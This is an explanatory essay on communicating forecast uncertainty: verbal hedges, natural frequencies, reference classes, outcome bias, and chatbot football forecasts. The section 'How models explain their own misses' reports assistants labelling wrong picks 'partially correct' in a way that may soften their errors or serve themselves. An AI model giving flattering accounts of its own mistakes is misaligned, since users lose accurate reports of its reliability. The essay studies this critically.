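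This measure, like others based on repeated answers, doesn't suit match forecasts, because a model can name the same favourite every time without putting its chance of winning near 100%. A better test would compare the phrase the model uses with the probability it states for the same match.

Words can convey uncertainty better than numbers, at least in small models. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on puzzles such as one about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. If the clues ruled out only one box, the model should have been unsure where the pencil was. It was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it answered in words such as "is" or "might", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, even though the researchers counted any rating below 5 as uncertain. They tested only this one small model, with its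 reasoning mode switched off, so larger models may behave differently.

Another approach is to choose the model's words by how people interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the averages from Vogel and colleagues to match each level of a model's confidence to a hedge. Individual readers still differ from the average, so when a model correctly uses "unlikely" for a 20% chance, some will think of 5% and others of 30%.

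## Are frequencies such as "6 times in 10" easier to understand than percentages?

"A 60% chance" and "6 matches in 10" state the same probability. Psychologists often recommend the second form, which they call a frequency format, but their best-known evidence comes from problems in which people have to combine several probabilities. Readers of a match forecast usually don't have to do that, so the evidence doesn't show that a frequency would make the forecast clearer. The main advantage of a frequency is that it can specify which matches the number refers to.

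### Combining a base rate with new evidence

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) used problems like this one. Among 40-year-old women who attend breast screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Bayes' theorem gives

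(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

or 7.8%. In an older study that they cite, 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%.

The problem is much easier in whole numbers. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. Counts like these, made by dividing one group into smaller ones, are called natural frequencies. They already include the base rate, so the reader needs only one addition and one division.

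Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students in Salzburg and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. The students solved 46% to 50% of the problems with natural frequencies and 16% to 28% with probabilities, depending on how many figures each problem gave.

*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers and found the same advantage. The version published in 2017 reported average success rates of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Most people still failed with natural frequencies, and Weber and colleagues found that many participants turned the counts back into probabilities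 and then got lost in the harder calculation. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), which tested 342 students, the benefit went mainly to those who were good with numbers.

People also don't seem to notice which format helps them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), almost nobody given percentages could interpret a test result, compared with nearly 30% of those given natural frequencies. Yet the two groups rated the information about equally useful.

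Football fans sometimes face this kind of problem. Suppose the outsider wins 20% of matches like Saturday's, and a tipster flags likely upsets. He flags 60% of the matches that outsiders win and 30% of the rest. If he flags Saturday's match, what is the outsider's chance of winning? In 100 such matches, the outsider wins 20, and the tipster flags 12 of those. He also flags 24 of the other 80. The outsider therefore wins 12 of the 36 flagged matches, or one in three. A chatbot should use these counts when it explains the answer.

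### A single probability

Natural frequencies help because they save arithmetic, but reading "60%" requires none. In a second experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, fifteen students attempted 24 problems in three versions each, all using percentages. Half of the problems described the chances of a single person, and the other half described shares of a group, such as the 80% of women with cancer who test positive. Describing groups didn't help when the calculation stayed the same. The students solved 66 of 540 problems about single people and 60 of 540 about groups.

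Writing the figures as separate counts wouldn't simplify the calculation. A reader might learn that 1 in 100 women have cancer, that 80 in 100 women with cancer test positive, and that 96 in 1,000 women without cancer also test positive. The reader would still have to do all the multiplication to work out how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, a review by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), describes a disagreement among psychologists about why natural frequencies work. One theory is that the human mind evolved to learn from counts of events. Another is that natural frequencies make it easy to see how each group fits inside a larger one. "6 in 10" contains only one group inside another, so on the second theory a count should add little to "60%". On the evolutionary theory it might still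 help, but the cancer problems don't test this, because they never ask people to interpret a probability on its own.

Researchers use the term "natural frequencies" both for a single probability written as a count and for several counts that people must combine, so the two uses are easy to confuse. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) illustrates natural frequencies with "57 out of 100 people have an infection", as opposed to a 57% probability of infection, and then cites the results of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, whose participants had to combine several numbers.

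### What 30% of rain means

There is better evidence that people can misunderstand a single percentage, often because they mistake what it is a percentage of. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) asked 750 people in five cities whether that forecast meant it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but only between a fifth and a third of people did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The most common answer in those cities was that it would rain 30% of the time, and people there most often picked the meteorologists' meaning as the worst of the three answers. Several people thought instead that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain,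 and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

The answers may partly reflect the wording, since "30% of the days like tomorrow" is an odd phrase. In a 1980 study that Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, which used longer and clearer options, only 3% of participants chose the time interpretation and 3% the area interpretation. But Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports on a survey of 450 US college students by the psychologist Susan Joslyn, in which only about half knew what the 20% in a 20% chance of rain referred to.

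The mistake had little effect on what people said they would do. On average, those who chose the days said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who chose the time and 51% for those who chose the region.

Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that forecasters should always state the reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. For a 30% chance of rain, they suggest adding that it will rain "in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction". The advice is sensible, but they didn't test whether the added explanation helps. They also didn't compare "30%" with "3 in 10", and many of the people they interviewed could convert one into the other without knowing what either referred to.

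### 60% of which matches?

A 60% chance of winning doesn't specify which matches the percentage refers to. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in GBH's *Pop Quiz 20 Percent Chance of Rain Do You Need an Umbrella* (2014), suggests interpreting a chance of rain by imagining a database of days with similar weather and counting how many had rain the next day. A similar database for football could give different percentages depending on which matches it included.

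Suppose that a home side has a striker who may not play, and that its chance of winning is 60% overall, or 70% if he plays. Suppose also that it has won four of its last ten meetings with this opponent, and that 1,240 of 2,000 home sides with similar odds won their matches.

| Reference class | Home side wins |
|---|---|
| Imagined replays, with the striker's fitness decided afresh each time | 60% |
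| Imagined replays, with the striker always playing | 70% |
| The last ten meetings of the two sides | 40% |
| Home sides with similar odds | 62% |

Readers can easily picture "6 times in 10" as six wins in ten replays of the same game. But nobody can watch those replays, and the number of wins would depend on which conditions stayed the same. If every condition stayed the same, including the wind, Laplace, a determinist, would have expected the same result every time.

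Past meetings are real matches that fans like to quote, but ten matches are compatible with any chance from about 12% to 74%, and most of the players in the older ones may have left. Teams with similar odds are the best of these classes for a chatbot because there are thousands of such matches and anyone can check the results. However, this class ignores anything about Saturday's match that the odds don't reflect.

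For sports, the class equivalent to the one in the suggested rain forecast is all the matches to which the same forecaster gave a 60% chance. A chatbot could say that its 60% forecasts are right about 6 times in 10, but only if someone has checked. Developers rarely publish such checks, so for most models this claim would be a guess.

### From percentages to 20 matches

To turn the market's 55/25/20 forecast for Brazil against Japan into counts, we need a number of matches that gives whole numbers for all three results. Ten would give 5.5, 2.5 and 2, which can't be rounded without distorting the forecast. Twenty is the smallest number that works:

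- 0.55 × 20 = 11 wins for the favourite
- 0.25 × 20 = 5 draws
- 0.20 × 20 = 4 wins for the outsider

A chatbot could therefore say, "In 20 matches with odds like these, you would expect the favourite to win about 11, draw 5 and lose 4." The word "about" is needed because, even if the probabilities are right, 20 real matches would split exactly 11–5–4 less than 5% of the time, and the favourite could easily win anywhere from 7 to 15.

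Someone who reads "6 in 10" may also think that the forecaster looked at ten matches, even if the figure came from betting odds or a guess. Naming the reference class helps prevent this misreading too. Thinking about several matches can also make a result seem less certain, since basketball fans gave less extreme forecasts when they saw a game listed with two others.

### When percentages work better

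People who read a count sometimes pay too much attention to the first number and too little to the second, which psychologists call denominator neglect. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi found that people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100. An outsider's chance of winning might likewise seem higher when written as "20 in 100" than as "1 in 5".

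It takes some work to see that 11 in 20 is less than 6 in 10, while 55% is obviously less than 60%. A chatbot that compares several matches should use percentages, or at least frequencies with the same total.

Woloshin and Schwartz tested single probabilities in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (2011), a randomized trial of ways to describe the effects of drugs. Overall, people understood percentages slightly better than counts out of 1,000, and noticeably better when they had to work out the difference between two treatments. The trial was about medicine, but its task resembles reading a match forecast much more than the cancer-screening problem does.

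### Chance of winning and margin of victory

A forecaster can also describe a contest by its expected margin. Elections offer the best-known example. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw one candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw that candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. The share varied at random from 45% to 55%, and the matching chance of winning from 13% to 87%. At the top of that range, people gave these answers on average:

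| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they stated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the vote share thought the race was nearly even, while people who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide. Some confused the two numbers. Among those who saw only chances of winning, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within one point of the number they had read. A football fan could similarly mistake 60% for a share of possession, although the wording "60% chance of winning" makes that less likely.

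A 55% vote share and an 87% chance of winning are less equivalent than Westwood and colleagues suggest. If the forecast vote share follows a normal distribution, the chance of winning depends on how many standard deviations the expected share is above 50%. An 87% chance with a 55% share implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. But half the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1 point and makes a candidate on 55% almost certain to win. People who thought the race was nearly even were therefore more wrong than the comparison with 87% suggests.

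In *High Chances and Close Margins*, Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018) found the same pattern in basketball. They showed 221 people either the chances of winning or the expected margins in points from published forecasts for four NBA games, and asked them to guess the other figure. The Golden State Warriors, for example, had an 84% chance of winning and an expected margin of 10 points. People who saw the chances overestimated the margin in all four games, while people who saw the margins underestimated the favourite's chance in every game except one that was almost even.

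To rule out a fault in the forecasts themselves, the researchers repeated the test with a jar of 99 red and green marbles, for which they could calculate the expected margin and the chance of a red majority exactly. In one case, these were 18 marbles and 81%. People made the same errors, even though they earned more for accurate answers.

The format also affected how people bet. Urminsky and colleagues told another 418 people that some of them would win $5, and let them bet any part of it on an NBA game. When the favourite had a 91% chance, people who saw that figure bet $2.39 more on the favourite than on the outsider. Those who saw the equivalent predicted margin, 14 points, bet $1.62 more. For a close game, the format made no significant difference. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* reports that the format affected betting regardless of how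 familiar people were with basketball.

Higher confidence was an improvement here. Each $1 bet on the winner paid $3, whichever team won, so betting the full $5 on a 91% favourite had the highest expected return. People who saw the favourite's chance of winning bet closer to that amount on it.

Showing people both figures didn't solve the problem in the election study. Those who saw both were less likely to give the same number for vote share and chance of winning, but they judged the chance of winning less accurately than people who saw only that chance. If a user asks who will win, a chatbot should give the probability of each result and leave out the expected goal difference unless the user asks for it.

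### Showing simulated results

Designers have tried to make probabilities easier to understand by showing individual outcomes. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible result, drawn at random from the forecast. A quantile dotplot is a still picture of, say, 50 dots, each standing for an equally likely result, so the reader can estimate a probability by counting the dots on one side of a line.

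In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (2015), Hullman, Resnick and Adar found that the animations helped people judge how reliably one quantity would exceed another, which is much like judging who will win. The animations made little difference to most questions about a single quantity. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tested dotplots by having people decide when to leave for a bus. With 50 dots, they earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than with no information about uncertainty. People also did better with the dotplots than with text that stated a probability.

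That last comparison is discouraging for a chatbot that can only write text, but a bus can arrive at any minute, while a match has only three results. There is less for a picture to add. A text reply can still imitate a dotplot by printing one letter for each match, with H for a home win, D for a draw and A for an away win:

HHHHHHHHHHH DDDDD AAAA

The chatbot should work out these 20 letters from the probabilities, as above, rather than simulate 20 matches at random. A random set would contain eight or fewer home wins about 13% of the time, which would mislead the reader about the favourite's chances. No one has tested whether a row of letters helps people more than "55%". The row takes up more space, so it is better suited to a user who asks what the percentage means than to one who just wants to know who will win.

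## What does an upset show about the forecast?

One upset shows very little about a forecast. If a chatbot gives each of five favourites a 70% chance on the same Saturday, the chance that all five win is 0.7⁵, or 17%. At least one will therefore fail to win 83% of the time, even if 70% was the right probability for each.

A single result gives some information about a forecast's accuracy. Suppose a user thinks a favourite's true chance of winning was either 60% or 70%, with no reason to prefer one figure, and the favourite loses. The favourite would lose 40% of the time if the first figure were right and 30% of the time if the second were, so the probability that the true chance was 60% rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%. An upset is much stronger evidence against an extreme forecast. If the two possible figures were instead 50% and 95%, the same defeat would raise the probability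 that 50% was right to 91%.

### How many matches it takes

Suppose a chatbot has given many favourites a 60% chance, and someone suspects that such teams win 70% of the time. They can test this by counting the wins and rejecting the 60% figure if the share of wins is too high. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of rejecting a correct forecast and a 20% risk of missing a real error.

Over n matches, the share of wins varies by luck with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.490/√n if the true chance is 60% and 0.458/√n if it is 70%. The first risk requires a cut-off 1.96 standard deviations above 60%, and the second requires the same cut-off to be 0.84 standard deviations below 70%. Together, these distances must equal the gap between the two rates:

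1.96 × 0.490/√n + 0.84 × 0.458/√n = 0.10

This gives √n = 13.45, so n is about 181. The cut-off is then 122 wins, compared with the 109 that a 60% chance would produce on average. Testing a forecast of 70% when the truth is 60% takes about 172 matches. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 740, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

A World Cup has too few matches for any of these tests, especially since the favourite's chance is near 60% in only some of them. A reviewer can pool forecasts at different probabilities to look for errors in a consistent direction, such as general underconfidence, but pooling can hide errors that cancel out.

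### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People often judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good.

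The researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to the decisions that had turned out well.

Another of their experiments is closer to a match forecast because the participants knew the exact probabilities. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Even the safe choice got a lower rating when participants learned that he would have won the $300.

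Baron and Hershey point out that when we don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is a reason to suspect that they had poor information. A chatbot's user is often in this position, so it is reasonable to lose a little trust after an upset. Losing trust would be less reasonable if the chatbot had said which news it had checked and how likely the upset was.

The sample of 20 was small, but a larger preregistered study replicated the finding. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) presented the heart operation case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one of the two outcomes. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

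Unlike the students in 1988, most of these people thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it shouldn't, and they showed the bias too. Some of the others may have taken "the outcome" to mean the risks of the operation, which should count.

### Managers, coaches and lucky goals

Professionals with a lot at stake show the same bias. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined how basketball coaches react to narrow results. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, an account by one of the researchers, the data covered more than 20,000 NBA games. Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, although teams that lost by one point had nearly the same record in the surrounding games as teams that won by one. Coaches also changed the line-up slightly more often when opponents had been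 unusually accurate with free throws, which coaches can't control. *Replication* (Meier, Flepp and Franck) found the same jump in line-up changes between narrow wins and narrow losses in the NBA.

*Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared football shots that hit the post and went in with shots from similar positions that hit the post and stayed out. Whether such a shot goes in is close to random, but managers' later decisions favoured the players who had scored. Journalists and fans also gave the lucky scorers higher ratings, according to the University of Technology Sydney's summary, *Don't confuse luck with skill when rewarding performance*.

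Clubs make a similar mistake with the managers themselves. *For What It's Worth* (van Ours, 2025) examined 264 mid-season changes of manager in the top five European leagues. It separated results from performance using expected goals, which estimate how many goals a team's shots would normally produce. Poor results in the last three matches made a change more likely in every league, even after the study allowed for performance in those matches and for the season's results compared with the odds. Poor performance had a statistically significant effect only in Germany. In France, the estimated effects of results and performance were about the same size, so the data don't show that French clubs ignored performance.

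Clubs that changed managers after a bad run then gained between 0.24 and 0.42 more points per match, depending on the league. Van Ours attributes this improvement to regression to the mean rather than to the new managers. When the clubs made the change, they were about four or five points below what the odds had predicted for the season so far. They were about as far below at the end of the season because their results had returned to what bookmakers expected.

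A user who switches chatbots after a weekend of upsets may be misled in the same way. The new chatbot will probably do better the following weekend even if the two are equally good, because a weekend with so many upsets is unusual.

### Which team the forecast names

Many people treat a forecast above 50% as a promise that the team will win. Forecasts of 51% and 49% for the eventual winner are almost identical, but only the first seems to have been right. *The Pick-the-Winner-Picker Heuristic* (Naborn and Bogard, 2024) calls this a preference for "categorically correct" forecasts.

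When people judge a forecast after an upset, the team it names may matter even more than whether its number is above or below 50%. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, told 112 Americans about a student who had forecast a college football game between A and B, which B then won. Of those who read that the student had given A a 70% chance, 51.8% called the forecast wrong, compared with 21.4% of those who read that the student had given B a 30% chance. The two forecasts mean the same thing, since such games almost never end in a draw.

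In a second experiment, Yeung asked whether the forecast was right. When the forecast had given B a 30% chance and B won, 55% said yes. Someone who read every probability as a prediction that the more likely result would happen should have said no, because a 30% chance for B made A the likely winner.

A Beijing version about basketball gave a weaker result. The wording had no significant effect on how many people called the forecast wrong, but it did affect how accurate they thought the forecast was. Almost half of the participants failed an attention check, which left only 75.

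Yeung also tested both possible outcomes, using a vote on student bus passes. These are the average accuracy ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Forecast | Proposal passes | Proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance that it will pass | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| 30% chance that it will fail | 3.79 | 3.74 |

The result strongly affects ratings of the first forecast but barely changes those of the second. If the true chance of passing is 70%, the first wording gets an average rating of 0.7 × 5.97 + 0.3 × 2.64 = 4.97, and the second gets 3.78. So a forecaster who wants to look accurate does better on average by naming the more likely result, despite the worse rating after an upset. People also generally seem to trust forecasts with higher numbers more. *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), a summary of research by Bagchi and Ince, explains that people focus on the event the forecast names, such as a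 win for Team A, and overlook the alternative.

A football forecast can give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so any upset is already included. This might soften the reaction to an upset, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Trust after a miss

Replacing "70%" with "likely" probably won't protect a forecaster from blame after an upset. In Collins and Mandel (2019), *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, people imagined that they had followed a financial adviser's forecast about a stock and become richer or poorer as a result. They then rated the forecast's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. In the larger second experiment (601 people), the combined rating averaged 5.50 when the more likely result had happened and 2.61 when it hadn't.

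For high probabilities, it made no difference whether the adviser used a word or a number. For low ones, an adviser who said "unlikely" again lost more credibility than one who gave a percentage when the event happened, but gained more when it didn't. Collins and Mandel think this is because "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 25% chance" is less clear as advice. Once they accounted for whether the implied advice had proved right, the forecast's numerical accuracy no longer correlated with the adviser's credibility. They therefore recommend that experts keep forecasts separate from advice. For a chatbot, that would mean saying Brazil have a 55% chance without suggesting a bet on them.

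The adviser in these experiments was human, and people may be less forgiving of software. Ding and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Wanting predictions to be exactly right may contribute to this aversion. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that many people prefer predictions with a better chance of being exactly right, even at the risk of larger errors. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be exactly right about a single match. But this work doesn't establish how people react when a chatbot gives a favourite a 70% chance of winning and the favourite loses, or whether a warning beforehand would help.

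### How models explain their own misses

After each World Cup match, Ding and colleagues gave the four assistants the final score and asked them to review their forecasts without searching the web. Each assistant had to label its prediction "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect", say how much luck had mattered, and name one factor it had missed and one it had given too much weight.

| Model | Wrong top picks | Share it called "incorrect" |
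|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 36 | 86% |
| Grok | 33 | 61% |
| Claude | 35 | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 36% |

ChatGPT called another 55% of its wrong picks "partially correct". Ding and colleagues treat the labels as a measure of honesty and write that ChatGPT "softens" its errors. But the question doesn't distinguish the pick from the forecast. If a model gives Brazil a 55% chance of winning and Brazil loses, the pick was wrong, but the model gave a 45% chance that Brazil wouldn't win. "Partially correct" could be an evasion or a fair description of that forecast.

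ChatGPT and Grok predicted the same result in all 104 matches, so they were wrong about the same 33. Grok labeled about 20 of those predictions incorrect, and ChatGPT labeled about 12 incorrect. The two models may have used the labels differently.

A model that avoids blame should still take full credit for its right picks, while one that treats a probability as rarely just right or wrong should hesitate over right and wrong picks alike. Claude called only 68% of its right picks "correct", the lowest share of the four models, so it was cautious about its successes as well. Grok called 94% of its right picks "correct" but only 61% of its wrong ones "incorrect", which looks more self-serving.

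Some of that difference would be legitimate, because upsets are more common in close matches, where the model was less sure of its pick. A better test would compare labels at the same stated probability. If "partially correct" is a fair description, a model should use the label more often after giving the loser a 45% chance than after giving the loser 80%, whereas the stated probability should make little difference if the label is an evasion. Ding and colleagues have published both the forecasts and the reviews, so anyone can run this test.

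The explanations are less reliable than the labels. The most common explanation, given for 62% of the wrong picks, was that the forecast had missed the outsider's well-organized defence. But the models were given only the score, and a score of 1–0 doesn't show whether the losing side faced a good defence or missed easy chances. The prompt also required the models to name a missed factor, even when there was none.

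Ding and colleagues suggest that future systems should give less weight to a favourite's talent when the favourite faces a disciplined defence. They draw this lesson only from the wrong picks, but many favourites presumably beat disciplined defences too. Over the whole tournament, favourites won more often than the models had predicted, so lowering every favourite's chances would have made the forecasts worse.

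### Reviewing Brazil against Norway

One of the assistants forecast Brazil's match against Norway at 55/25/20, and Norway won 2–1. In its review, the assistant called the forecast incorrect and said it had missed Norway's historical record against Brazil and Norway's counter-attacking, helped by the striker Erling Haaland. But before the match, it had mentioned both Haaland and the historical record as reasons an upset was possible.

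A sound review would start with the stated probability. The assistant gave Norway a one-in-five chance of winning, so the result was not very surprising.

The next question is what the assistant could have known when it made the forecast, a day before the match. If the odds at that time implied a 35% chance of a Norway win, or if the assistant had overlooked an injury to an important Brazilian player, the forecast was poor whatever the result. If the odds were also close to 20% and there was no such news, the assistant had probably used the available information well. The assistant couldn't check either point in its review because it had no web access.

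The last comparison is with the assistant's record on other matches with similar probabilities. One tournament has too few matches to check this precisely, but all four assistants were underconfident about their top picks, so there is no sign that they generally overrated favourites.

Norway's win should still affect the next forecast. Someone who had thought Norway's true chance was equally likely to be 20% or 30% should now favour 30% by three to two, and rate Norway slightly higher in the quarter-final.

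## What can sport test about uncertainty communication, and do the results carry over?

There seems to be no published experiment in which laypeople read a language model's match forecasts in different wordings. Forecasting studies score the models' probabilities without showing them to readers. Communication studies test readers, but usually the forecaster is human or the subject isn't sport, as with the house prices that Holstein and colleagues used. Sport would be a good setting for the missing experiment, though some results would probably carry over to other subjects better than others.

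### The closest experiments so far

*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) came closest. Just before the 2024 Olympics, 273 people estimated one team's chance of winning in football, handball or field hockey matches (70 in total). Before estimating, they saw a percentage labelled as an AI's for some matches, one labelled as an expert's for others, and no percentage for the rest. The researchers had actually produced all the percentages themselves by raising or lowering a realistic figure based on betting odds. The high and low versions were about 15 percentage points apart.

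Estimates were 4.75 points higher after the high version than after the low one, so they moved about a third of the way. The effect was 1.3 points larger with the AI label, but this difference was not statistically significant. Half the participants said that neither source had helped them, but their estimates still moved by 2.7 points.

The researchers varied the forecast's label but not its wording. Participants had nothing at stake, and the study ended before the matches began, so it couldn't measure how they reacted to an upset.

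Other studies have varied the source too. Wunderlich and colleagues report that *Overconfidence, gender, and authority attribution in algorithmic versus human advice* (Güner Gültekin and Sınıksaran, 2025) also found no significant difference between AI and human advice on football. *The Social-Proof Effect in AI and Expert Framing* (2026) studied the framing of predictions with 290 people and real fixtures from Brazil's second division. But in three experiments, *Expertise matters* (Buechner, Stadler Blank and colleagues, 2025) found that students saw betting tips from an AI as less expert than tips from a human and were less likely to follow them.

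One possible reason for the conflict is that a tip is a recommendation, while a probability leaves people to decide for themselves. Another is that people's opinions of AI may not match how they use it. In the Olympic study, 29% of participants called the expert the most helpful source and only 17% chose the AI, yet the AI's figures influenced their estimates at least as much as the expert's did. An experiment on wording should therefore measure what people do as well as what they say.

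*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested the right kind of variation, but on medical questions rather than sport. The experiment had 404 people answer these questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine that expressed doubt in different ways. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people were less confident in it and less likely to agree with it. The questions already had answers, so the doubt was entirely epistemic, whereas a match forecast also has to convey that the result is still open.

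### An experiment with real matches

The missing experiment would use a real model's forecasts of upcoming league matches. The researchers would keep the matches for which the model's forecast is close to the market probability, then show each reader the same forecast in one of four wordings:

| Wording | For a 60% forecast |
|---|---|
| Chance | I think there's a 60% chance that the home side will win. |
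| Sure | I'm 60% sure that the home side will win. |
| Frequency | In 10 matches with odds like these, I'd expect the home side to win about 6. |
| Word | The home side will probably win. |

Petridis and colleagues note that AI systems mostly express uncertainty in words, so the version in words matters. The model should pick the phrase itself, since users might never see a phrase chosen by the researchers.

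The experiment would also vary what the model knows. In the hour before kick-off, once the clubs have published their line-ups, the researchers would run the model both with and without them. The match is the same, so the two forecasts differ only in epistemic uncertainty. Half the readers of the forecast made without line-ups would also see a sentence such as "I haven't seen the line-ups, and the home side's chance is about 70% if their striker plays and 50% if he doesn't." Combining these three conditions with the four wordings gives twelve versions.

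Line-ups often change the forecast as well as the uncertainty behind it. Over many matches these changes should cancel out, because the average of well-made updates equals the earlier forecast. The researchers could also look separately at matches where the line-ups were as expected and the forecast stayed at 60%, so that readers see the same number whether or not the model has the team sheet.

### What to measure

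A study should ask readers what chance they think the chatbot gave the home side and what chance they would give it themselves. If the chatbot describes a 60% chance as "probably", a reader who takes that to mean 75% has misunderstood the forecast, while a home supporter who correctly reads it as 60% but puts the chance at 80% disagrees with it. Readers should also estimate the chance of a draw. In the Olympic study, people who saw no forecast overestimated the chance of a win on average, and Wunderlich and colleagues suspect that they forgot about draws.

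A small stake is necessary because people can repeat a number without acting on it. The researchers could let each reader choose between £2 if the home side wins and £2 if a lottery with a known chance of winning succeeds. The lottery's chance starts at 40% and rises in steps of five points. A reader who believes the home side has a 62% chance should choose the match until the lottery reaches 65%, then switch. Both options pay the same prize, so a dislike of risk shouldn't affect where the reader switches. Nobody can lose their own money.

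Researchers could test whether readers know what further information would help by letting them choose one more item to see before they decide, such as the line-ups, the last ten meetings or the league table, or answer that nothing would help much. Line-ups are the best choice if the model hasn't seen them. Without this test, the extra sentence might seem useless, because a reader could correctly report 60% with or without it.

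Suppose a reader can bet £1 of the researchers' money on the home side at fixed decimal odds of 1.8. If the home side has a 60% chance of winning, the bet makes 8p on average. A reader who checks the line-ups first can bet only when the striker plays. Those bets make 26p on average, or 13p when the skipped bets are counted as zero. Checking the line-ups is therefore worth 5p on average.

The best way to measure trust is to ask people whose forecast they would rely on, before the match and again after the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed people an algorithm's forecasts, a human's, both or neither, then asked whose future forecasts should determine their pay. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to choose it, even when it had beaten the human. In the new experiment, readers would choose between the chatbot's forecast and their own for the next match.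 The choice before the match would help researchers tell whether an upset had reduced trust or readers had never trusted the chatbot. If the chatbot gave each predicted winner a 60% chance, about 40% of readers would see the predicted winner fail to win, leaving plenty of readers in both groups to compare.

### How many readers?

The Olympic study makes it possible to estimate the sample size. After allowing for differences between matches, its estimates had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points between people and 16.1 points within each person's answers. If each reader judges ten matches, the variance of a reader's average is 3.4² + 16.1²/10, or about 37.5. Detecting a two-point difference between two versions, with the usual 5% and 20% risks of error, takes

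2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 37.5 / 2² ≈ 147 readers per version

or nearly 1,800 for all twelve.

Measuring effects on trust takes far more readers than measuring how people interpret a forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran ten of the twelve experiments in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* on upcoming games. Participants made a forecast, saw one from a statistical model or a human advisor, and in most of the experiments chose which of the two would determine their bonus. Adding a range to the advice, such as a 75% chance that the teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total, made people about three percentage points more likely to choose it. If each reader made a single choice, detecting an effect of that size would take about 4,400 readers per version. Repeated choices reduce the number, but the largest of these experiments still used 3,842 people with 13 games each. A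 study with 150 readers per version could measure interpretation, but not small effects on trust.

### Why sport suits the experiment

Researchers usually can't tell whether a forecast was badly worded or gave the wrong probability, because nobody knows the right one. The betting market provides a good estimate of the right probability for nearly every professional match, so researchers can separate a reader's misunderstanding from the model's mistake.

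Matches are also plentiful, and Schröder and colleagues point out that the major football leagues provide dozens a week. Unplayed matches avoid a problem with past events. Researchers can tell a model to forecast from an earlier date, but they can't remove what it has learned since.

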